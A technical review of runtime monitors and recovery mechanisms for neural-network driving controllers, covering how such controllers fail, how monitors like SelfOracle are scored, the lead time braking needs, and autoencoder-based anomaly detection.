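# Runtime monitoring and recovery for unsafe behaviour in autonomous driving controllers

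## Learned driving controllers and how they fail

The controller of an automated vehicle is the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. In many research vehicles it is a neural network trained on recordings of human driving. Such a controller can drive well for hours and then leave the road in conditions missing from those recordings, such as rain, darkness or an unfamiliar road layout. Engineers try to guard against this with runtime monitors and recovery mechanisms. A runtime monitor checks the vehicle while it drives and raises an alarm when it calculates that a failure is likely. A recovery mechanism tries to return the vehicle to safe driving once it has begun to go wrong. How much either can help depends on how learned controllers fail and how quickly.

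### End-to-end and modular controllers

An end-to-end controller is a single network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands. The usual research example is DAVE-2, a steering network from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained it by imitation learning, or behavioural cloning, on data from about 72 hours of human driving. Each training example pairs a camera image with the steering command the driver gave at that moment. Training adjusts the network's roughly 250,000 parameters to reduce the mean squared error, the average squared difference between its command and the driver's. The examples have no labels for lane markings or road edges.

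Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few images of a car that has drifted, and a network trained to imitate them has no examples of how to return. The DAVE-2 team therefore added images of a car shifted or rotated in its lane, partly from two side cameras and partly by computation, and paired each with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds. This method covers only the deviations that the engineers think of. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test robot that followed a bicycle path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off it. Its training images included sideways shifts but no rotations, and adding rotations fixed the problem.

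DAVE-2 steered about 98% of the time on a typical local drive, excluding lane changes and turns. By mid-2020, its successor PilotNet averaged about 500 km of highway driving between human takeovers.

A modular system splits driving among separate programs. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, describe this design in Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, two widely used systems. A perception module detects and tracks nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and a prediction module estimates where they will go. The planning module then chooses a path for the car, which the control module converts into steering, throttle and braking. Another module works out the car's position. A monitor can read the messages between these modules, whereas an end-to-end network offers only its input, output and internal activity. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving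 Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, thought it unclear which design would prevail. Much of the research on monitors uses DAVE-2, an end-to-end network, or a similar model.

### Why one wrong steering angle is not yet a failure

Errors are harder to identify in steering than in handwritten digit recognition, where anyone can see that a network has misread a digit. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, which introduced the monitor SelfOracle, Stocco and Calzana (2019) observe that the best steering angle for a new situation is generally unknown. Even if it were known, nobody could say in advance how large a deviation should count as an error. The appropriate angle changes with speed, and the same angle produces different paths on different cars and road surfaces. Partly for that reason, NVIDIA's engineers later had PilotNet output a desired path and left the steering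 to a separate program.

The effect of steering errors depends on how they add up. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, point out that random errors from one moment to the next may cause only a slight wobble, while a lasting bias to one side ends in a crash. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.85 m to spare on each side. If it travels at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and heads two degrees off the lane's direction, it drifts sideways at about 0.47 m/s and reaches the line after 1.8 seconds. DAVE-2 runs at 30 frames per second, so it would issue more than 50 steering commands in that time, and one bad command would hardly matter if the rest were good.

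Codevilla and colleagues tested how well prediction error indicates driving quality. They trained 45 models, measured each one's error on recorded driving, and then had it drive in a simulated town. With the usual single forward camera, the correlation between mean squared error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two of the models had similar prediction error, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. Two findings complicate the idea that failures come from slowly accumulating errors. The crashing model typically mistimed a turn, and a short, large error at the wrong moment can be enough to cause a crash. An error measure that summed deviations over successive frames also predicted success no better than plain absolute error.

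Those results came from simulation, but a recent study with a full-size car supports them. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) fed artificially distorted camera images to a DAVE-2-style network while it steered a Volkswagen along a city street at 20 km/h. One image filter barely changed the network's output on recorded data (a mean squared error of 0.10), but the car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops produced eight times the error, but the car completed the route with the raindrops at full intensity.

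The same team's modular system, which located obstacles by laser scanner (LiDAR), was just as unpredictable. Under one kind of noise, it kept about 94% of its normal detections on recorded data but failed after a tenth of the route, whereas with laser points randomly removed it kept only 74% and finished every run. The researchers noticed that parked cars disappeared from the detections for a few frames and then reappeared, which may have disrupted the planner. *MoDitector* (2025), by contrast, reports that random noise in one module's output seldom caused a modular system to fail unless the noise was extreme. In both studies, errors measured inside the system did not reliably predict the vehicle's behaviour.

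Stocco and Calzana define misbehaviour at the level of the whole vehicle. A network misbehaves in a test when its outputs cause the surrounding system to break a requirement. This broad definition covers jerky steering, weaving about the centre line and harsh braking as well as crashes, although their experiments concern only collisions and departures from the road. Those two are failures, meaning safety-critical misbehaviour. Usage varies between papers, and Grewal and colleagues treat "misbehaviour" and "failure" as synonyms.

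### Unfamiliar conditions and faulty models

Grewal and colleagues take two causes of failure from an international standard on road-vehicle safety. The first is a condition outside the controller's training, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution. NVIDIA's team encountered such a condition before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017. They had tuned their car on the demonstration course during an unusual rainy spell, and it drove worse when the sun came out because its recordings of the course came from wet days. New fencing and banners around the course then made it fail to stay in its lanes. The team fixed both problems by retraining on site with fresh recordings.

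The second cause is a fault in the model itself, for example from bad training data or poor network design. At one stage, PilotNet's predicted path jittered from frame to frame, which engineers eventually traced to wrongly labelled training data. The car smoothed out much of the jitter and still drove reasonably well, which helped to hide the fault. Grewal and colleagues study this cause with deliberately faulty copies of DAVE-2, which occasionally leave the road even in the same sunny weather as in training. Model faults may also explain a result in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). All four AI-based driving systems in the study had safety failures in traffic situations that were not among the most critical, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the affected scenario types. End-to-end systems had many more of these failures than modular ones.

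The boundary is not sharp. Grewal and colleagues count inadequate training data as a model fault, which could also describe a network that was never trained on snow. The distinction still matters for monitoring. A monitor that compares camera images with the training images, as SelfOracle does, can detect heavy rain, but it has almost nothing to detect when a faulty network is driving on a sunny road.

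### From first anomaly to aftermath

Suppose a car whose controller was trained in sunshine drives at 30 mph into heavy rain. Stocco and Calzana simulated a similar situation. In light rain the car no longer kept to the centre of the road, and in heavy rain at night it drove off the road. The table lists five points in such an episode, with illustrative times.

| Time | Point | The car in the rain | What can act |
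|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Anomaly appears | The rain thickens, but the car still holds its lane | A monitor can raise an alarm, and a preventive intervention can slow the car or switch to a fallback |
| 4 s | Misbehaviour begins | The car drifts from the lane centre | Recovery can steer it back or stop it |
| 6 s | Last moment at which action helps | The wheels are close to the road edge | Only an immediate correction still works |
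| 7 s | Failure | The car leaves the road | Nothing can now prevent the failure |
| Later | Aftermath | The car is off the road | Braking and a call for help can limit further harm |

A preventive intervention is an automatic action between the alarm and the start of misbehaviour. Recovery starts after misbehaviour has begun. A fallback, meaning a simpler and trusted way of driving or stopping, can be used for either. If the monitor raises its alarm at 3 seconds and the failure occurs at 7 seconds, the lead time is 4 seconds. Only the first 3 seconds of that are usable, during which the car travels 40 m. An alarm at 6.5 seconds would be correct but too late to be useful.

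The last useful moment is the hardest of the five to locate, because it depends on speed, grip and the action taken. Braking from 30 mph to a standstill at 4 metres per second squared, a plausible rate on a wet road, takes 3.4 seconds and 22 m. A steering correction may need much less. Two studies use a figure of 3 seconds, which is best read as a convention. Grewal and colleagues, relying on earlier work in the same simulator, treat 3 seconds before the failure as enough to avoid it at 30 mph. Cheng and colleagues also give their monitor a 3-second horizon, based on research on seat belts that tighten before a crash, but warn that it does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

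The points do not always come in this order. With a faulty model in good weather, there may be no visible anomaly, and the episode starts with the misbehaviour. Some failures also follow very little misbehaviour. When Lambertenghi and colleagues blanked out parts of the camera image, the car strayed about a fifth further from its normal path in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. With the filter that ended in a collision near the end of the route, it strayed no further than usual. Their measurement stops 5 m before the failure, roughly 0.9 seconds at that speed. An average over a whole run could hide a late drift, but if the failure was as abrupt as it looks, a recovery mechanism would have had about a second to act.

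Stocco and Calzana divide their recordings into a window of about 3 seconds in which the alarm should come, a "reaction period" of more than 4 seconds, the crash or road departure, and a "healing period" of more than 5 seconds. In their account, self-healing would take place in the reaction period, before the failure, rather than in the healing period, which follows it. They exclude the healing period from scoring so that the car is safely back on the road before scoring resumes.

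### Why researchers study failures in simulation

Most of the evidence on monitors and recovery comes from two simulators. The Udacity simulator, built on a video-game engine, has closed tracks for lane keeping. A person drives the car to record training data, and the network trained on that data then drives it. Stocco and Calzana added a third track, a day-night cycle, adjustable rain, snow and fog, and a detector that logs each collision or road departure and returns the car to a safe position. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the second simulator, also called CARLA, which is free software. It simulates towns with traffic, pedestrians and changing weather, and reports when a car collides or crosses onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. It suits tests of modular systems and of crashes between vehicles, and Cheng and colleagues ran Apollo in it in 2026.

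Public recordings of real driving are little help, since the ones that Stocco and Calzana considered contain no crashes. The images in a recording also stay the same however the controller steers. Failures that build up over time need a closed-loop test, in which the controller's actions change what the camera records next. On real roads such tests are expensive, and some scenes, such as a child running in front of the car, are too dangerous to stage. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that a simulator lets researchers reproduce and measure the same failure safely. Stocco and Calzana collected 765 labelled collisions and road departures in simulation.

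Simulator results may not carry over to real roads. NVIDIA's team tested PilotNet in a simulator that shifted real video to match the simulated car's position. In 2019, PilotNet's simulator scores kept rising while its driving on the road became less stable. The network had learned to steer by faint distortions that the shifting left in the images, which are absent on real roads. The rain in the Udacity experiments consists of 100 to 10,000 computer-drawn particles per second, and a monitor that detects it reliably has not yet been tested with water on a real windscreen.

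## How warnings and recoveries are scored

Researchers score a runtime monitor by comparing its alarms with the failures that followed. They must decide how early an alarm has to come, and whether to count frames, stretches of a few seconds or whole drives. These choices can change the results for one monitor severalfold. Recovery mechanisms need separate measures because they start only after the car has begun to misbehave.

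### Recall, precision and the scores built on them

Scoring starts from four counts. A true positive (TP) is a failure that the monitor predicted, and a false negative (FN) is a failure that it missed. A false positive (FP) is a stretch of safe driving with an alarm, and a true negative (TN) is a stretch of safe driving without an alarm. In the table, P stands for precision and R for recall.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
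|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of failures that the monitor predicted |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alarms that were right |
| False positive rate, or false alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of safe stretches with an alarm |
| F1 score | 2PR / (P + R) | Balance of precision and recall |
| F3 score | 10PR / (9P + R) | The same, with much more weight on recall |

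The F1 and F3 scores are both calculated as (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where P is precision, R is recall, and β is 1 for F1 and 3 for F3. Grewal and colleagues use F3 because a missed failure is far worse than a false alarm. A monitor with 80% recall and 40% precision has the same F1 score, 0.53, as one with 40% recall and 80% precision, but the first has an F3 score of 0.73 and the second 0.42.

F3 also depends heavily on how common failures are in the test data, so scores from different test sets are not comparable. A useless monitor that is always in alarm has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of test windows that precede a failure. Its F3 is 0.91 if that share is one half, but only 0.09 if it is one in 100.

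Most monitors compute a number for each moment and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold raises recall and produces more false alarms. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false positive rate for every threshold, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Researchers often report the area under each:

- Area under the ROC curve = ∫ R d(FPR), where FPR is the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen moment before a failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe moment, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5.
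- Area under the precision-recall curve = ∫ P dR. Guessing gives roughly the share of moments that precede a failure, which may be only a few per cent.

The ROC area and the precision-recall area can give very different impressions of the same monitor. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, tested how well a monitor that reads the internal activity of a trained driving network could predict collisions, route deviations and traffic violations such as running a red light. On one network, DriveTransformer, the ROC area was 0.833 and the precision-recall area 0.261. They then lengthened the period that counts as "before an event" from one second to three, without retraining the monitor. The ROC area fell from 0.856 to 0.803, while the precision-recall area rose from 0.176 to 0.315, largely because more frames counted as positive.

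The area under a curve also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, whereas a car drives with one. How researchers choose that threshold can change which monitor scores better. Liang and colleagues first chose thresholds on the test routes, so that at most 5% of safe frames had an alarm. Their monitor then gave an average of 0.70 seconds of warning, against 0.63 for a simpler one that checks whether the car's recent plans are consistent. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand on other routes, as a manufacturer would have to, the simpler monitor gave more warning (0.71 seconds against 0.62) and predicted more events (60% against 44%), with slightly fewer false alarms.

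### Labelling a recorded drive

Researchers must label each part of a recording before they can count true and false positives. Stocco and Calzana divided their simulated drives into stretches of consecutive frames, at about 10 to 12 frames per second, and labelled them by working backwards and forwards from each failure.

| Stretch | Length | An alarm counts as | No alarm counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
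| Normal window | 30 frames, about 3 s | False positive | True negative |
| Anomalous window | 30 frames, about 3 s | True positive | False negative |
| Reaction period, up to the failure | 50 frames, over 4 s | Not scored | Not scored |
| Healing period, after the failure | 60 frames, over 5 s | Not scored | Not scored |

Under this scheme, a correct alarm comes roughly 4 to 8 seconds before the crash. If the only alarm comes 3 seconds before, the failure counts as missed, although 3 seconds may be enough to prevent it. An alarm 10 seconds before the crash counts as false, even if the rain that triggered it goes on to cause the crash.

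When failures occur in quick succession, a later one counts only if a full anomalous window and reaction period fit between it and the previous healing period, which takes 140 frames, or about 12 to 14 seconds. This rule probably explains why the results cover 526 anomalous windows although the dataset contains 765 failures.

Grewal and colleagues instead take the monitor's highest output in one-second windows up to 3 seconds before the failure, and count false alarms on separate drives in normal sunny weather. Both teams tested SelfOracle, but Grewal and colleagues looked for alarms in the last 3 seconds, while the other team looked for alarms at least 4 seconds ahead, so their recall figures measure different things.

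### Frames, windows and drives

An invented example shows how much the unit matters. A monitor watches 100 ten-minute drives at 10 frames per second, and ten of the drives end in a failure. In the 90 safe drives, it raises 45 half-second alarms, each inside a single window and spread over 36 drives. In eight of the ten drives that end in a failure, it is in alarm for one second of the last three before the failure. In a ninth, its only alarm comes several minutes too early. The false alarms in the table come from the safe drives only.

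| Unit | False alarm rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 225 of 540,000 (0.04%) | 80 of 300 (27%) | 80 of 305 (26%) |
| 3-second window | 45 of 18,000 (0.25%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 53 (15%) |
| Whole drive | 36 of 90 (40%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |

The same alarms give a false alarm rate of 0.04% or 40%, depending on how they are scored. Scoring by drive also counts an alarm as a success even if it came minutes too early.

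Real monitors show the same effect. On a driving network called VAD, Liang and colleagues compared their monitor with an older one, Task-Aware Risk. Their monitor had much higher recall when scored by frame (56% against 11%) but slightly lower recall when scored by event (71% against 74%). Task-Aware Risk raised an alarm only briefly before each event, but a brief alarm can be enough to start braking. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of 5.3% by short interval and 10.0% by window for the same threshold. The rate by window is higher because a window counts as an alarm if any interval in it does.

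A per-frame rate also doesn't measure how many separate alarms there were. *LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor on 30 minutes of normal driving in the CARLA simulator. The monitor gave false alarms on 8.29% of frames, about two and a half minutes in total. A filter that suppresses brief flickers cut this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds. Those 18 seconds could be one long alarm or dozens of short ones, which a passenger would experience very differently. Such filters usually delay correct alarms too, so evaluations should also report their effect on lead time.

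Stocco and Calzana merge long alarms. They assume that the first false alarm starts a self-healing procedure, so they drop later windows in which the same alarm continues. This is reasonable for counting interventions, but it doesn't show how long the monitor stays in alarm, which can be roughly estimated from their results. One version of SelfOracle raised no false alarms in the drives with bad weather and changing light, so its counts give the total number of normal windows in those drives, 16,242. Another version has only 8,649 scored normal windows in the same drives, of which 1,027 are false positives, giving the published rate of 11.9%. If the missing 7,593 windows were all continuing alarms, as the merging rule implies, that version was in alarm for about 53% of the normal windows. Many of those alarms were arguably justified, since the weather was unlike the training data, but a car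 that stopped or slowed for each of them would still spend about half its time doing so.

Scoring by whole drive can also mislead when failed and safe drives differ in length, because a longer drive gives a monitor more chances to raise an alarm. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with robot arms. In one simulated set of tasks, every failed attempt ran until the time limit, while successful attempts ended earlier. A monitor that used only elapsed time would have flagged every failure, with false alarms on 10.1% of successful attempts. The researchers removed this advantage by scoring each attempt only up to the length of the shortest recorded attempt at that task, after which elapsed time did no better than chance.

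### False alarms per hour and rare failures

False alarm rates per window are easier to judge when converted to alarms per hour. Stocco and Calzana report rates of 4.6% and 0.2% for one version of SelfOracle in normal conditions, at two threshold settings. An hour contains 1,200 windows of 3 seconds, so these rates correspond to about 55 and 2.4 false alarms an hour. Because of the merging, 55 is an upper limit on the number of separate alarms, but not on the time spent in alarm.

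Precision depends on how often failures happen, and test drives contain far more of them than real driving. If p is the share of windows that precede a failure and F is the false positive rate, then

P = Rp / (Rp + F(1 − p)).

In Stocco and Calzana's bad-weather drives, p was about 3%. Suppose a controller on real roads fails once per 1,000 hours, so p is one in 1.2 million, and the monitor predicts 80% of failures at either threshold.

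| False alarm rate by window | Precision when p = 3% | False alarms per 1,000 hours | Precision at one failure per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | about 35% | 55,200 | 1 alarm in 69,000 is right |
| 0.2% | about 93% | 2,400 | 1 alarm in 3,000 is right |

On the road, 2,999 out of every 3,000 alarms would be false from a monitor whose alarms are nearly always right in the test. For half of its alarms to be right, the monitor could raise only 0.8 false alarms per 1,000 hours.

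Showing that a monitor has a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of driving. If it raises no false alarms in N hours, and false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, that rate is below about 3/N per hour with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.8 per 1,000 hours would therefore take about 3,750 hours without a false alarm. Thirty minutes without one, the length of the *LSRE* test, would show only that the rate is below about six per hour.

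### When an alarm should trigger an action

Low precision does not by itself make a monitor useless, because a crash costs much more than a needless stop. Let q be the chance that a failure will follow the alarm if nothing intervenes. Let S be the cost of a needless stop, C the cost of a crash, and w the chance that the action prevents the crash. The expected costs are:

- If the car acts: (1 − q)S + q(1 − w)C
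- If it does not act: qC

Acting is cheaper when qwC is greater than (1 − q)S, which gives the rule

act if q > S / (S + wC).

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop and the recovery action works 80% of the time, acting on alarms is worthwhile when more than one in 8,001 is correct. The monitor with 2.4 false alarms an hour meets this threshold, but the one with 55 does not. Over 1,000 hours, the better monitor causes 2,400 needless stops and prevents 0.64 crashes on average, a benefit equal to avoiding 6,400 needless stops.

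The result is sensitive to side effects. Suppose one needless emergency stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision as bad as the crash the system is meant to prevent. The 2,400 stops then cause 2.4 crashes while preventing 0.64, and the required precision rises to about one in 730. A needless slowdown does less harm than a needless stop, so slowing down can be worthwhile after alarms that are too unreliable to justify an emergency stop. The chance w shrinks towards zero as the failure approaches, so a late alarm has to be more reliable than an early one to justify the same action.

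Recall and precision do not measure losses of this kind. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore proposes three measures for the whole system. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is the hazard that remains. Together they equal the hazard without a monitor. Availability cost is the performance lost when the monitor rejects outputs or stops the system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied these measures to a vision system for landing aircraft. Together, the monitors correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the values of S, C and w, which differ between an aircraft that can abort its landing and try again and a car in traffic.

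### How much lead time a car needs

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres. The table uses 7 m/s² for hard braking and 3 m/s² for gentler braking. Other studies assume similar limits for hard braking, with 7.5 m/s² in *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) and 8 m/s² in *ReactBench-AD* (2026).

| Speed | Braking | Time to stop | Distance | Lead time needed | With a 0.5 s delay |
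|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 7 m/s² | 1.9 s | 13 m | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| 30 mph | 3 m/s² | 4.5 s | 30 m | 2.2 s | 2.7 s |
| 65 mph | 7 m/s² | 4.2 s | 60 m | 2.1 s | 2.6 s |
| 65 mph | 3 m/s² | 9.7 s | 141 m | 4.8 s | 5.3 s |

Lead time runs from the warning to the moment the car would hit the obstacle if it kept its speed. For a stationary obstacle or a road edge straight ahead, the lead time needed is half the time the car takes to stop, because a car braking steadily to a stop averages half its initial speed and so takes twice as long to cover the same distance. A car cutting in leaves less time.

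Grewal and colleagues treat 3 seconds as sufficient at 30 mph, and by this calculation that is enough even for gentle braking. At 65 mph, 3 seconds are enough only if the car brakes hard and almost immediately. A lead time measured in a low-speed simulation should therefore not be assumed to be sufficient on a motorway.

Unlike braking, moving 1.8 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² takes the same time at any speed, about 0.95 seconds, provided that the tyres grip and the next lane is free. At 65 mph, a car can still swerve about a second after it has become too late to brake. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines time to brake and time to steer as the times left until the last moment at which each manoeuvre still avoids the collision, and time to react as the longest such time. For an obstacle 3 seconds ahead at 65 mph, time to brake is 0.9 seconds and time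 to steer is 2.05 seconds, so time to react is 2.05 seconds.

An alarm can come before the impact and still be too late. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) proposes measuring from the moment when the collision becomes unavoidable. Its algorithm checks each moment of a recorded crash for any remaining evasive path, given how the other vehicles went on to move. An alarm is in time if it comes before the last such path disappears. *ReactBench-AD*, which inserts obstacles into the path of driving models, uses a simpler test. It labels a collision unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the original path could prevent it. Such collisions occurred only when the obstacle was half a second ahead, where they made up 22% and 28% of the samples in its two datasets. The test ignores steering, so a swerve might have prevented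 some of them.

Studies also average lead times in different ways. Liang and colleagues count every missed event as zero seconds. Their monitor predicted half of the events on DriveTransformer, so its average lead time of 0.70 seconds corresponds to about 1.4 seconds for the events it predicted. They also counted only alarms in the last 2 seconds before an event, which capped lead times at 2 seconds. With a 3-second limit, the same monitor's average rose to 0.98 seconds.

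If an alarm flickers before an event, its lead time can be measured in two ways. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026), a study of predicting when other drivers will change lanes, measures "first-touch" lead from the first alarm and "sustained" lead from the point after which the alarm stays on. First-touch lead is the right measure if one alarm triggers an irreversible action, and sustained lead is right if the car waits for confirmation. The study also reports recall at a required lead, which is the share of events with at least d seconds of warning. This is the most useful measure for a safety engineer, who can set d from the stopping table. Recall may fall sharply when a minimum lead is required. In the study of driver takeovers, one setting predicted 33% of events, but only 20% at least a second ahead.

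### Recall at a fixed number of false alarms

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real driving, combines most of these ideas. It contains 205 hours of recordings from 173 drivers whose cars had driver-assistance systems. From five seconds of data, a model has to predict whether the driver will switch the assistance on, or take back control, within the next three seconds. *BATON* sets the threshold so that the model raises a fixed number of false alarms per hour, then reports the share of events the model predicts and how early it predicts them.

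At one false alarm an hour, the best model predicted 28% of takeovers. It predicted 24% at least 2 seconds ahead and 12% at least 3 seconds ahead. Allowing two false alarms an hour raised recall only to about 30%. Recall for switching the assistance on was 7% at one false alarm an hour. The takeover model looks better by a conventional measure, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.48, four times the level of guessing. One false alarm an hour corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% per 3-second window, which is stricter than either SelfOracle setting above.

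These results do not show how well monitors predict controller failures, because the events in *BATON* are transitions between driver and automation, and a driver may take over just to leave the motorway. Much of the measured success also comes from cases where the driver had already begun to act. When Wang and colleagues withheld the pedal and steering inputs and used only data from at least a second before the driver intervened, recall at one false alarm an hour fell to 2% at most. The reporting format would still suit failure monitors, because it gives the number of interruptions, the share of events predicted and the warning time together.

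### Scoring recovery

Recovery needs counterparts to these measures. Four cover most of what matters:

- **Time to recover** runs from the start of misbehaviour until the car is driving safely again. It includes the delay before the mechanism starts.
- **A needless activation** is one that starts when the car was not misbehaving or would have corrected itself. Like false alarms, these are best counted per hour.
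- **A failed recovery** is one that ends in a collision or road departure, or runs out of time.
- **A repeated failure** is one that follows a successful recovery within a stated period, often because the original cause is still present.

Recovery scores depend on a definition of "driving safely again". For example, the car might have to stay within half a metre of the lane centre for 3 seconds. *CRRL* (2026), which trains a simulated car to recover, uses a much weaker definition. Recovery starts after a collision, after a departure from the road, or when the car has stood nearly still for more than 50 simulation steps. It counts as successful once the speed exceeds 5 km/h, and as failed if that takes longer than 30 steps. This suits a stalled car, but a car that leaves the road at 20 km/h counts as recovered as soon as the mechanism starts, wherever it is heading. The rule also does not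 cover what happens afterwards. Cars in the *CRRL* evaluation needed between 5 and 9 recoveries per episode on average, so many of the successes did not last.

Average recovery time can mislead, as average lead time can. Suppose a recovery mechanism starts ten times, succeeds six times after 2 seconds each, and reaches its 10-second limit four times. The average is 2 seconds if only successes count, but 5.2 seconds if each failed attempt counts as 10 seconds. If half of the successes lead to another failure within a minute, only three of the ten activations produced a lasting recovery.

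Recorded drives cannot show whether a recovery action works. Once an alarm makes the car slow down, the predicted failure may never happen, so a correct alarm looks the same as a false one. A closed-loop test avoids this problem by running the same simulated drives with and without the recovery mechanism. If 20 of 100 drives fail without the mechanism and 8 fail with it, and 3 of those 8 were safe without it, then the mechanism prevented 15 failures and caused 3. Reporting only the drop from 20 to 8 would hide the failures it caused.

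## Monitors that check camera images against the training data

A controller trained on sunny roads is more likely to fail in heavy rain, so a monitor might predict failures by measuring how much each camera image differs from the training images. SelfOracle, which Stocco, Calzana and colleagues published in 2020, works this way. It uses only the camera images, so engineers can add it to a car without changing or inspecting the driving network. It also needs no recordings of failures. This is useful because engineers can't list in advance all the conditions that will make a controller fail, and they would already have trained it on the ones they could list.

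### How SelfOracle decides to raise an alarm

SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to copy its input. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the network learns to keep features that many of the training images share, such as the shape of the road. An autoencoder trained only on normal driving should therefore rebuild a sunny road fairly well and a snowstorm badly.

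The reconstruction error e is the mean squared difference between the camera image x and the rebuilt image x′:

e = (1 / WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

Here W and H are the width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum runs over every pixel in every channel.

SelfOracle then needs a threshold for e. The obvious method is to count how often normal images exceed each candidate value, but large errors are rare in normal driving. If no recorded image reaches a candidate threshold, the count gives a false alarm rate of zero, which is too optimistic. Stocco and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve to the errors and use its tail to estimate how often rare values occur. They chose the gamma distribution, which covers only positive values and has a long right-hand tail:

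f(e) = β^α · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

The shape α controls how lopsided the curve is, the rate β sets its scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is α/β. Maximum likelihood fitting finds the α and β that make the observed errors most probable. It sets β to α divided by the mean error and finds α by successive approximation.

The argument for a gamma curve is that if each pixel's error follows a bell curve around zero, the sum of the squared errors follows a gamma distribution. This is strictly true only if the errors are independent and have equal spread. For one version of SelfOracle, the fit gave a shape parameter α = 15 and β = 392. Thirty independent pixels would produce that shape, but a camera image has thousands, so errors in different pixels must be correlated. The gamma curve is therefore a convenient approximation, and its tail needs to be checked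 against real drives.

The threshold θ is the error that a share ε of normal images would exceed, so θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F is the cumulative gamma distribution. With α = 15 and β = 392, the mean error in normal driving is 0.038, and the thresholds are as follows.

| Accepted false alarm rate per frame (ε) | Threshold (θ) | Multiple of the mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.065 | 1.7 |
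| 0.1% | 0.076 | 2.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.086 | 2.3 |

Cutting the accepted false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the threshold by only 16%, so a small error in the curve can make the actual rate very different from the intended one.

SelfOracle's final step is to average the errors of the last k frames and compare the average with θ, because one odd frame could push the error above the threshold without affecting the driving. Suppose k is 4, θ is 0.065 and the latest errors are 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.07. Two of them exceed the threshold, but the average is 0.06, so there is no alarm. If the next error is 0.09, the average rises to 0.073 and the alarm starts. Results changed little for k between 4 and 15. At 10 frames per second, a 15-frame average lags about 0.7 seconds behind the images.

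### Seventy-two drives in changing weather

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in the Udacity simulator with three steering networks: DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. Ten laps of human driving on each of three tracks supplied 124,638 training images. Each network then drove two laps of each track under eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulated drives at up to 30 mph. One condition matched the training data, four added either a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, and three combined the day-night cycle with one kind of weather. The researchers ran the monitors on the recorded images afterwards, so no alarm affected the driving.

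The study compared five models for rebuilding an image. The simple autoencoder has one hidden layer, the deep one has five layers, and the convolutional one uses filters that scan the image for local patterns. The variational autoencoder encodes each image as a probability distribution instead of a single code. The fifth model, an LSTM (a network with a memory for sequences), predicts the current frame from the frames before it. The baseline was DeepRoad, an earlier method. The rates in the table are calculated per 3-second window, and recall and precision come from the drives with changed light or weather.

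| Monitor | ε | Recall | False alarm rate, normal driving | False alarm rate, changed conditions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| Variational | 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |
| Simple | 5% | 72% | 5.2% | 10.6% | 30% |
| Simple | 1% | 60% | 0.2% | 5.3% | 34% |
| Deep | 5% | 56% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 30% |
| LSTM | 5% | 10% | about 0% | 0.7% | 31% |
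| Convolutional | 5% | 4% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 19% |
| DeepRoad | 5% | 33% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 12% |
| DeepRoad | 1% | 21% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 11% |

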